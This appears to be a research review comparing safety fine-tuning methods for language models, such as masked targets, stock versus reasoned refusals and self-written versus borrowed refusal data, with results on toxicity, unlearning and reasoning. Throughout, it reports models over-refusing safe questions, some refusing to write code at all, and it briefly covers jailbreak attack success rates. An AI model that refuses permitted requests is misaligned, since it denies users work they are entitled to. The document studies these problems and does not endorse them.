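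The fourth and fifth rows test rigid targets more directly. Both runs used the same loss at the flagged tokens. Everywhere else, one run trained the model to reproduce its own stored token, while the other trained it to match its full original distribution. Matching the distribution raised the share of unchanged replies from 23% to 40% and removed more toxicity. The stored tokens were fully rigid targets because Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most likely token instead of sampling. The runs also used different learning rates and different weights on the flagged tokens, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

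Even the best version changed far more replies than a minimal update would have. Only 8.2% of the original replies were toxic, and the model always chose its most likely token, so a perfect update would have left about 92% of replies identical. A small shift in probability can change which token is most likely, and that can change the rest of the reply. Such shifts may explain much of the gap, but the gap also shows how far a trained model can end up from its target.

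The summarisation results were less favourable to TNT. The comparison lists only one TNT variant among the versions that removed at least 75% of the inventions. Its summaries were about as similar to the originals as those from unlikelihood training, scoring 49 against 50 on BLEU (a measure of word overlap), but they contained 67 stray question marks instead of 324. On a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, TNT preserved the original summaries better when the required reduction in inventions was no more than half. For larger reductions, the baselines preserved more but had many more obvious faults.

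Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with labelled, human-written comments instead of the model's own replies. A summary score for similarity across all levels of toxicity reduction fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for TNT, and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the baselines. The source of the training text therefore mattered nearly as much as the loss. All of these similarity scores come from new inputs for the same task, so they don't measure whether removing toxic replies affected other tasks, such as translation.

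### Later uses on code and refusals

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a masked target on larger models. Its method, PROD, makes a model forget copyrighted code, insecure code or outdated functions by setting the target probability of each token of the unwanted code to zero and rescaling the rest. Most of the tests used CodeLlama-7B, and HumanEval was the measure of general ability. Earlier unlearning methods reached about 90% on the paper's forgetting score for copyrighted code but lost more than 60% of the model's coding ability. Some of the resulting models refused to write code at all.

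Two of the baselines used a fixed template answer such as "I don't know". *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the template relative to the unwanted code, while *negative preference optimization* (NPO) uses no template and only lowers the probability of the unwanted code. Jiang and colleagues scored each method by how often it beat other methods on either forgetting or coding ability without doing worse on the other measure.

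| Task | PROD, masked target | DPO, with template | NPO, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted code | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Insecure code | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Outdated functions | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

PROD did best on all three tasks. On two of them, the method without a fixed answer also did clearly better than DPO, which trains toward one. Both did badly on the third, copyrighted code. These results fit the idea that a fixed answer adds damage, but DPO also lowers the probability of the unwanted code, so they are weak evidence about plain SFT on refusals.

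For refusals, the most closely related method is ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues. If a model samples its own answers to harmful prompts and a classifier discards the unsafe ones, the remaining answers follow p⁺ exactly at the level of whole answers. In practice, there may be too few of them. Lee and colleagues tried a version that drew five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. A prompt with 20% safe answers would be kept only 0.03% of the time, so the data came mostly from prompts the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate rose slightly, from 19.6% without training to 21.3% with it.

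When an instruction to refuse was added during sampling, the same average fell to 4.5%. The instruction makes refusals common enough to collect, but it may favour some refusals over others, in which case the target is no longer the minimal one. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting change exceeds the smallest possible one by at most ln(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of acceptable answers. If it raises them all by the same factor, V is zero and the change is the smallest possible. ThinkSafe's rigid targets are therefore samples from a distribution that may be close to the minimal one.

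Other recent methods limit the change by concentrating it on a few tokens. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself under a safety instruction, using 500 of the model's own answers to harmful prompts. The two differed most in the first few tokens, especially on words that open a compliant answer, so the four-word example above is fairly realistic. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies its KL loss only to a small set of tokens typical of refusals. Neither method uses the masked original as its target, so the 2024 finding that a masked target avoids disfluency still needs a direct test on refusals.

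### What masking leaves behind

A ban covers only the tokens someone has marked. If a developer bans "Sure" but forgets "Here", rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "Here" from 0.20 to 0.50, and the model still opens with compliance half the time. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that removing a token with probability p multiplies every other token's probability by 1/(1 − p), so most of the freed probability goes to the likeliest alternative, often a synonym. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TNT could raise the probability of similar bad words that nobody flagged.

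Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to make the most likely candidates about equally probable. This suits unlearning, where the model should seem ignorant, but giving the four openings in the example equal probability would leave half the total on "Sure" and "Here". Their result on how much of an answer needs to change is more transferable. They had Llama 2 7B forget facts about fictitious authors while a KL term limited changes to its predictions for other tokens. Suppressing only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase lowered a general utility score from 0.628 to 0.624, while suppressing all the tokens lowered it to 0.609. The model also forgot better with the narrower change.

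The remaining tokens may also be incoherent. If the banned token had a probability of 98%, rescaling multiplies every other token's probability by 50, so a nonsense token at 0.1% rises to 5%. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues kept only the most likely remaining tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%. Their method performed worst without this step.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem that arises when software masks tokens during generation to force a strict format. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in such a format, a model gave the correctly formatted but wrong answer 27. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model gave correct, valid answers 15% of the time under masking alone. The rate rose to 39% when the model first wrote an unconstrained draft as context, because the draft made the permitted tokens more likely.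 Lee and colleagues' refusal instruction makes refusals more likely in much the same way.

Masking whole answers with a classifier also concentrates the classifier's errors in the target. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 95% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the classifier passes every refusal but also 2% of the harmful answers. The accepted refusals then make up 5% of all the original answers, and the accepted harmful answers make up 1.9%. After rescaling, more than a quarter of the target is harmful. If the model already refused half the time, the same classifier would produce a target that is only about 2% harmful.

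### Single tokens and whole answers

Banning bad tokens one at a time does not generally give the same result as conditioning on a good answer. In the following invented example, the original model opens with "I" or "Well" equally often:

| Answer | Original probability | Bad second tokens masked | Conditioned on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "I will" | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
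| "Well, no" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Well, sure" | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Both new distributions give zero probability to the two compliant answers. Token masking leaves the first word at fifty-fifty, because neither "I" nor "Well" is unacceptable on its own, so "Well, no" becomes ten times as likely as before. Conditioning shifts probability towards "I" as the first word, because that opening usually leads to a refusal. The KL divergence from the original distribution is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, for conditioning and 1.20 nats for token masking.

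Reddy and colleagues show that token masking divides the probability of each permitted answer by the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. Answers that the model was least likely to complete acceptably therefore gain the most. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction: weight each candidate token by the probability that the answer will end acceptably if that token comes next. Estimating this probability takes a lot of computation, because it depends on everything the model might write afterwards. TNT therefore makes the smallest change at each prefix, given the labels, but not necessarily the smallest change to the distribution of whole answers.

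The reverse problem arises when training constrains only the opening. A model with the right distribution over first tokens can still write "I can't recommend this, but here is how". *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) describes a defence for code models that combines both kinds of target. It preserves the model's full original distribution at the start of the answer, then trains the model on every token of a fixed refusal so that the refusal continues once it has begun.

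### A small change on one prompt can be a large one elsewhere

The KL divergences in this section measure change only on the training prompt. The effect on other prompts depends on the similarity kernel described earlier. In the gardening example, the minimal target was closer to the original on the harmful prompt, but the first step towards it spread more refusal than the first step towards the fixed "Sorry".

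The number of weights that change is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that training can alter a few weights and transform the model's behaviour, or alter all of them and leave its outputs the same.

A guarantee for harmless prompts requires measurements on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues derive such a guarantee for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers. The average score can change by at most (1 − α) + √(δ/2), where α is now the share of the original model's harmless answers that the safety filter accepts, and δ is the KL divergence from the filtered answers to the trained model. If the filter accepts 99% of answers and δ is 0.02 nats, accuracy could still change by up to 11 percentage points. The bound holds only for the kinds of prompt used to measure α and δ, and a loss applied to harmful prompts alone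 controls neither. To control δ, developers must add harmless prompts to the training, for instance with a KL anchor.

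## Does a stock refusal phrase do more damage than a reasoned refusal?

A sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits any harmful request, so a developer can pair it with thousands of prompts. A reasoned refusal explains what is wrong with a particular request, so its wording varies. Both are rigid targets if the model learns them by SFT, so comparing them changes only the text, not the loss function. In most such experiments, the stock phrase causes more over-refusal. The evidence on lost reasoning ability is mixed, partly because reasoned refusals also differ from stock ones in length and content.

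### Taking a refusal apart

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits safety answers into a stock refusal and a *rationale*, the part that explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the answers to 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset in several versions. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models with no earlier instruction training on each mixture, for ten passes over the data. A judge model scored the answers, counting evasive or preachy answers to harmless questions as refusals, and its scores closely matched those of human raters.

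The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MaliciousInstruct is a set of plainly harmful requests.

| Content of the 256 safety answers | Safe XSTest questions answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
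| Rationale, with the stock refusal as the last sentence | 60% | 4% |
| Rationale in general terms ("this kind of behavior") | 66% | 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence and keeping the rationale raised the share of safe questions answered from 39% to 71%. On the other three models, the gain was 24 to 28 percentage points. The pattern held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples. Llama answered fewer safe questions after training on the stock sentence followed by a rationale than after training on the stock sentence alone.

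The rationale-only model was at most slightly less safe. It answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 2% for the comparison model, but when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, the figures were 2% and 0%.

Length does not explain the result. The stock refusals averaged 89 characters and the rationales 361. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which averaged 98 characters, all four models still answered substantially more harmless questions than they did after training on the stock refusals.

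Much of the harm from a stock refusal seems to come from beginning every safety answer in the same way. The "Thank you for asking!" row is the most informative about rigidity, because that phrase refuses nothing. Putting it before every rationale still cut the share of safe questions answered from 71% to 44%, compared with 39% for the stock refusal. In the training data this opening appeared only before rationales, so the model could learn it as the start of a refusal. Using fifteen different refusal sentences recovered half of the loss caused by the stock refusal, and moving the stock sentence to the end recovered about two thirds.

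### Why the opening matters

Kim and Kim argue that a repeated opening lets the model tie refusal to superficial cues, such as the word "kill", instead of the request's meaning. To test this, they blanked out one token of a question at a time and measured how much the entropy of the answer's first token changed. They then judged by hand which kind of word mattered in 79 safe XSTest questions. For the rationale-only model, a meaningful part of the question mattered in 78 cases. For the model trained on both parts, a meaningful part mattered in only 7 cases and a risky-sounding word in 48.

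In another experiment they attached the stock refusal only to prompts containing one keyword, about 51 of the 256, and used the rationale alone for the rest. The model with the refusal attached to "shoot" answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% for the rationale-only model. The rates for the other keywords also dropped, but not all of these drops are convincing. For "money" the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to any of the other four words. With 50 questions per keyword, that six-point difference is three questions.

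The formula for a single training step suggests another reason a stock phrase may do more damage. Suppose training on harmful prompts raises the logit of an opening by 2 on a harmless question about balloons. If the opening is "I'm sorry", with a starting probability of 1%, its probability rises to about 7%. If it is "Counterfeiting", from a rationale about forged money, its probability might start at one in a million and rise to about seven in a million. An opening that fits any prompt can therefore spread more easily than one that names the requested act, which mostly stays confined to prompts about that act.

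This would explain the order of the rows in the table. Fifteen varied refusals help only partly, because each still fits any question, and general rationales do worse than specific ones for the same reason. However, this explanation is inferred from the formula, and Kim and Kim's experiments do not distinguish it from the one they give. Specific rationales also contain more information about what makes a request harmful, which could help by itself.

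The refusal wording affected over-refusal far more than general capability, on which it had no clear effect. Across six benchmarks, the averages for the three main versions lay between 53.3% and 54.1% on Llama and between 46.2% and 47.7% on Mistral 7B. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, but in no consistent direction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rationale-only version scored about 6 points below the version with both parts on Llama, but about 4 points above it on Mistral.

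### Reasoning models and the safety tax

The largest capability losses occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang and colleagues compared two sets of 1,000 refusals. In DirectRefusal, the thinking is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and only the refusal after it varies. SafeChain, an existing dataset, contains long passages of thinking that a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote about each request. Huang and colleagues used SFT for five passes over the data, with no ordinary examples mixed in.

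On the model s1.1-32B, average accuracy over AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. MATH-500 accuracy alone fell from 91.6% to 48.8% with DirectRefusal, well below the 65.2% that the underlying Qwen model scored before reasoning training. The next table shows GPQA accuracy for all three reasoning models tested and the share of harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer.

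| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal always reduced accuracy more than SafeChain, but it also made the models far safer, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy each dataset would remove at the same level of safety. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points and removed no harmful answers. On the other two models, it reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal for each point of safety gained, though this may be because the last few harmful answers are the hardest to remove without losing accuracy.

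The fixed sentence may also do a particular kind of damage. A model that sees one short thought 5,000 times, and never a long one, could learn to stop thinking early, which would lower its accuracy even if its underlying ability were intact. SafeChain differs from DirectRefusal in the length of its thinking, in its content and in who wrote it, and any of these could have protected the habit of long reasoning. (The next section deals with authorship.)

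The ranking was different for a smaller model. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal data lowered its average reasoning score from 45.0% to 40.6% and SafeChain data lowered it to 39.9%, so the long reasoned targets did slightly more harm. The DirectRefusal model also refused 83.6% of the safe XSTest questions. A target that causes heavy over-refusal is therefore not necessarily the one that harms reasoning most.

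Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, kept more of the setup constant. They fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, once with plain SFT and once with *reasoning-augmented SFT*, in which the safety answers contain a chain of reasoning before the decision. They also tried ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This requires paired answers, so ORPO used a different training set of 11,179 prompts. The table gives the share of safe XSTest questions refused.

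| Model | Before training | Plain SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal on every model, and the models also complied with fewer harmful requests on StrongREJECT, which presents such requests in plain and disguised forms. Llama complied with 34.3% of them after plain SFT and 6.7% with reasoning. The rate fell from 31.0% to 7.9% for Gemma and from 7.4% to 4.3% for Qwen.

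The over-refusal figures are weakened by how Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals, which was by searching for set phrases. Under this method, a refusal in the model's own words counts as helpful, and reasoning-augmented training makes such answers more likely. This may explain part of Gemma's fall from 36.0% to 0.8%. Kim and Kim used a stricter judge that avoids the problem, and still found a large advantage for reasons over stock phrases.

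The reasoning also changed how the models compute a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction" for each model by subtracting its average internal activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. This suggests that the reasoning changed more than the surface wording, but it does not show whether the resulting mechanism interferes less with other behaviour.

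### The same rules in different words

Refusal style can matter even without added reasoning. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) wrote one set of safety rules in different ways and had a teacher model answer the same prompts under each. One version was a plain list of rules. Another was a creed, in which the assistant refuses as a matter of moral identity. A third was the same creed with added examples of the assistant describing its own worldview. The last kept the creed's tone and commitments but dropped the identity language, which made the refusals shorter and more direct. Each version supplied 130 training examples, 100 of them refusals, for three small chat models.

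Before this training, the models refused 56.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful tasks. Averaged over the three models, the rate rose to 59.4% with the plain rules, 62.7% with the creed, 60.4% with the creed and worldview examples, and 75.1% with the direct style. Within each model, MMLU scores for the four versions differed by at most 0.24 points.

So wording alone can determine how strongly a model learns to refuse from a small set of examples. This complicates every comparison in this section, because a style that seems to do less damage on harmless prompts may just provide weaker safety training. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so its scores can't show whether the direct style also caused more over-refusal. The one hint that it did came from some copyright tasks, where the smallest model asked for missing text or context instead of refusing properly. Zhang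 reads this as possible overgeneralisation.

The near-constant MMLU scores contrast with the collapse that Huang and colleagues found. Zhang trained small LoRA matrices for 100 steps on models that do not rely on long reasoning, whereas Huang and colleagues updated every weight of long-reasoning models. The safety tax probably depends on the training method and the type of model as well as on the training text.

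### Learning to refuse or learning one sentence

A refusal rate cannot show whether a model has become more likely to refuse in general or has only learned to produce one string. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, devised a test that can. Nothing is generated in it. Every model scores the same bank of stored texts, so chance differences in sampling cannot affect the result. The test has four steps:

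1. Take 26 plainly harmful requests.
2. Pair them with four groups of texts: the model's own most frequent refusals, the favourite refusals of other models, 24 generic refusals, and harmful answers that the original model once gave.
3. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each text, using at most its first 16 tokens.
4. Subtract the same figure for the original model.

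A model that has learned to refuse should show a rise for all three groups of refusals, whereas one that has learned a specific string should show a rise for the group it favours and a fall for the other two.

They applied the test to two methods for resisting jailbreaks. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) trains on disguised harmful requests, raising the probability of a fixed refusal and lowering that of a harmful answer. In their own method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), the model answers a disguised request, and training moves its distribution at each token towards that of a frozen copy that is given the plain request. For comparison, they ran SFT on the frozen copy's stored refusals. Both ASD and this SFT run included a loss that limits change on benign prompts. The table shows the change in nats per token.

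| Model and method | Own favourite refusals | Other models' favourites | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT (one round) | +0.63 | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.60 |

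After DAT, both models had learned a fixed refusal string. A fall of 9.60 nats per token on other perfectly good refusals means that a typical token became nearly 15,000 times less likely. This is the effect predicted earlier for a rigid target, which keeps lowering the probability of "I" after the model has begun to refuse with "Sorry". DAT also penalises harmful answers directly, so the fixed text may not explain the whole drop. The SFT run has no such penalty and shows the same pattern much more weakly.

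DAT made the models' answers to harmful requests far less varied, while ASD did not. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of 100 harmful requests. The original Qwen model gave 99,699 different answers out of 100,000. After DAT it gave 268, and a single answer made up 99.66% of the total. After ASD it gave 99,981. For Llama, the counts were 67,289 for the original, 161 after DAT and 72,999 after ASD.

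DAT also made the models unreliable when a response did not begin with the learned refusal sentence. When given the first few tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the DAT models often stopped early or fell into a loop instead of refusing or complying. In one case, the Qwen model was given the opening lines of a keylogger program and repeated the Chinese word for "why".

Varied refusals did not make the model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The original Qwen model answered 84% of the safe XSTest questions. DAT lowered this to 50% and ASD to 31%. On Llama the two methods were about even, at 42% and 44%, down from 80%. Qwen's refusals were mostly flat after DAT, while nearly all were indirect after ASD. One indirect refusal called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it.

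ASD made both models harder to attack, which may account for some of its over-refusal. For Qwen, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of harmful requests after ASD, compared with 44% after DAT. A separate pair of Llama runs, trained for one round on the same prompts without the loss on benign prompts, gives a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded on 1% of requests after ASD and 4% after SFT, so the two models were almost equally safe. In the bank test, ASD again raised every group of refusals, while SFT raised only the most favoured ones. But the ASD model answered none of the safe XSTest questions, and the SFT model answered only 1.2%. Concentrating on one refusal string and refusing harmless requests are evidently different kinds of damage, and using a distribution as the target prevented only the first.

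### From hard refusals to safe-completions

Some developers have moved away from stock refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The best-documented case is OpenAI's, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the request's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks, but answered "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a blunter prompt for the same information.

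*Safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, evaluates the answer instead of the request. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with the product of its helpfulness and safety scores, both between 0 and 1. A stock refusal phrase is safe but gets a low reward because it isn't very helpful. With invented numbers, it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and a detailed harmful answer 1 × 0 = 0.

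Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained model more helpful on 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. In a larger, automatically graded test on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, the safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends and about as safe on the rest.

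These results favour the new training as a whole, but they are weak evidence about rigid targets. OpenAI mainly changed the reward, and in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, not on stored ones. The largest gain in the automatic test, more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale, came on malicious prompts. That scale gives a hard refusal the lowest possible score, so a model that explains its refusals scores higher almost by definition. On benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the gain was small. All the prompts concerned safety topics, so the results do not show how either model handled unrelated questions.

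## How much of the damage comes from training on another model's words?

SFT on refusals written by another model also teaches that model's vocabulary, formatting and way of working through a problem. This could explain part of the damage from SafeChain, whose long refusals came from DeepSeek-R1. To find out how much, researchers have to train on fixed texts in every condition and change only which model wrote them.

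### Refusals in the model's own words

ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, has the model write its own training data:

1. Take the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, and freeze a copy of the model.
2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The frozen copy then writes its reasoning and a refusal.
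3. Have the copy answer the harmless prompts with no added instruction.
4. Discard every answer that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels unsafe.
5. Run SFT on the remaining answers for three passes, leaving the instruction out.

The model learns to give refusals that it previously wrote only when instructed to refuse, but now without that instruction. This approach assumes that the model can already recognise a harmful request and complies because it tends to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a base model with no earlier safety training may be unable to recognise harmful requests.

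The closest comparison is with SafeChain itself, because both datasets use the same prompts and number of passes. STAR-1, another dataset in the comparison, contains 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons from written safety policies. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe (own words) | SafeChain (DeepSeek-R1's words) | STAR-1 (a larger model's words) |
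|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9% | 64.4% | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2% | 69.6% | 69.3% | 68.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7% | 67.6% | 64.1% | 64.5% |

ThinkSafe preserved more reasoning ability than SafeChain on six of the seven models, by 3 to 4 points on five of them. All seven models also did better with ThinkSafe on Lee and colleagues' safety average, which combines three harmful-answer rates with the over-refusal rate. ThinkSafe's reasoning advantage therefore doesn't come from weaker safety training.

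Training on another model's words does not always reduce accuracy, however. On Qwen3-8B, all three datasets raised it by more than 2 points. SafeChain also barely changed the accuracy of the two smaller R1-Distill models. These models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text, but familiarity with its style does not fully explain the result, because R1-Distill-8B had learned the same way and lost 3.6 points.

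SafeChain and ThinkSafe also differ in content, because SafeChain's procedure includes no instruction to refuse. The earlier test of ThinkSafe without its instruction is a closer comparison, because it used SafeChain's filtering rule. On Qwen3-8B, the safety average (lower is better) was 21.3% with the model's own answers and 29.4% with DeepSeek-R1's. Adding the instruction made a difference about twice as large as this 8.1-point gap.

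### Swapping data between two small models

Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B. They had each model generate a dataset under the refusal instruction, then trained each on the other's data. Both models lost reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when trained on its own data.

Imitating a weaker reasoner can't explain why either model got worse. After training on text from R1-Distill-1.5B, the weaker of the two, Qwen3 fell 22.6 points to about 42%, well below the 53.8% that R1-Distill-1.5B itself scores. R1-Distill also lost reasoning ability when it trained on text from the stronger Qwen3.

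R1-Distill's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data and by only 8.0 with its own, so stronger safety training may explain some of its lost reasoning ability. ThinkSafe's datasets also contain answers to harmless prompts, and the swap presumably changed which model wrote those too. The 22.6 points therefore measure the harm from a whole dataset written by another model, of which refusals are only a part.

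Lee and colleagues also measured how predictable each dataset was to the untrained student, using *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the student predicted every token with certainty. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's (average losses of 0.44 and 1.99 nats per token). Yet training on STAR-1 left this model's reasoning score unchanged at 65.0%, so the harm from unfamiliar text is evidently not proportional to how unfamiliar it is.

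Training a model on its own words is not enough to prevent the damage either. In another test, Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. The model had still written the refusals itself, but they no longer matched its usual pattern of reasoning before answering. Average accuracy on R1-Distill-8B fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, the same score as with SafeChain.

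### Refusals from another or an older model

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares training on a model's own answers with training on fixed answers from other sources, using the same method for both. The method repeatedly finds a direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. Normally the original model writes the training data, which consists of refusals to 5,000 harmful prompts and answers to 4,700 harmless ones. In the alternative version, Llama 3 8B wrote the refusals, and most of the answers to harmless prompts came with the Alpaca dataset.

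On Gemma 2 2B, the self-written data gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate and 5.6% higher compliance with harmless prompts than the outside data, with similar accuracy on general benchmarks. The difference in safety is small in absolute terms. The main results imply an average success rate of about 1.7% across the four attacks with self-written data, so the rate with outside data would be about 3%. Coalson and Hong also used a KL loss to keep the model close to its original distribution on harmless prompts, which may have protected its general ability whichever data they used. They tested only one model and changed the source of the refusals and the harmless answers at the same time.

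The training text can also come from an earlier version of the same model. Developers often reuse training data across model generations, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call such data "stale". Their method takes a harmful request that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers inside a jailbreak, and uses the model's plain refusal as the SFT target for the jailbreak version. In the stale variant, the refusals used to train the Gemma 3 models came from Gemma 2, and those used to train Gemini 2.5 Flash came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

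| Model | Author of the refusals | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions answered | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | The model itself | 33.7% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Previous generation | 3.9% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The model itself | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Previous generation | 6.1% | 83.3% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
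| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model itself | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Previous generation | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 84.9% |

Over-refusal does not track who wrote the targets here. In each pair, the model that resisted more attacks also refused more harmless prompts, whether its targets were fresh or stale. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each run, which may have made training stronger in some runs than others. The harmless test sets were also small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

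All three models scored lower on MMLU after training on stale refusals than after training on their own, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the confidence intervals clearly overlap for two of them. The two Gemma models scored at least as well after training on their own refusals as they did before. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% before training in the paper's other experiments. If the tests are comparable, it lost about five points with either set of refusals, and who wrote the refusals accounts for at most half a point.

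The paper's clearest evidence against stale data comes from *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The stale targets came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older and weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on these targets, but only to 89.1% when it was trained on its own. However, the training examples were mostly reasoning and multiple-choice questions, so Gemini was learning GPT-3.5's way of answering the kind of question MMLU contains. This is different from refusal training affecting unrelated tasks. Gemma 2 27B's MMLU score did not fall when it was trained on the same GPT-3.5 answers.

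### When the borrowed refusals make a model less safe

The multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues found that safety itself got worse. After SFT on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts, all three students gave more harmful answers on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 prompts in ten languages. The increase was 1.4 points for Llama 3 8B, 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and 16.6 for Gemma 2 2B. Across repeated runs, the increases for Qwen and Gemma were consistent, but Llama's could be due to chance.

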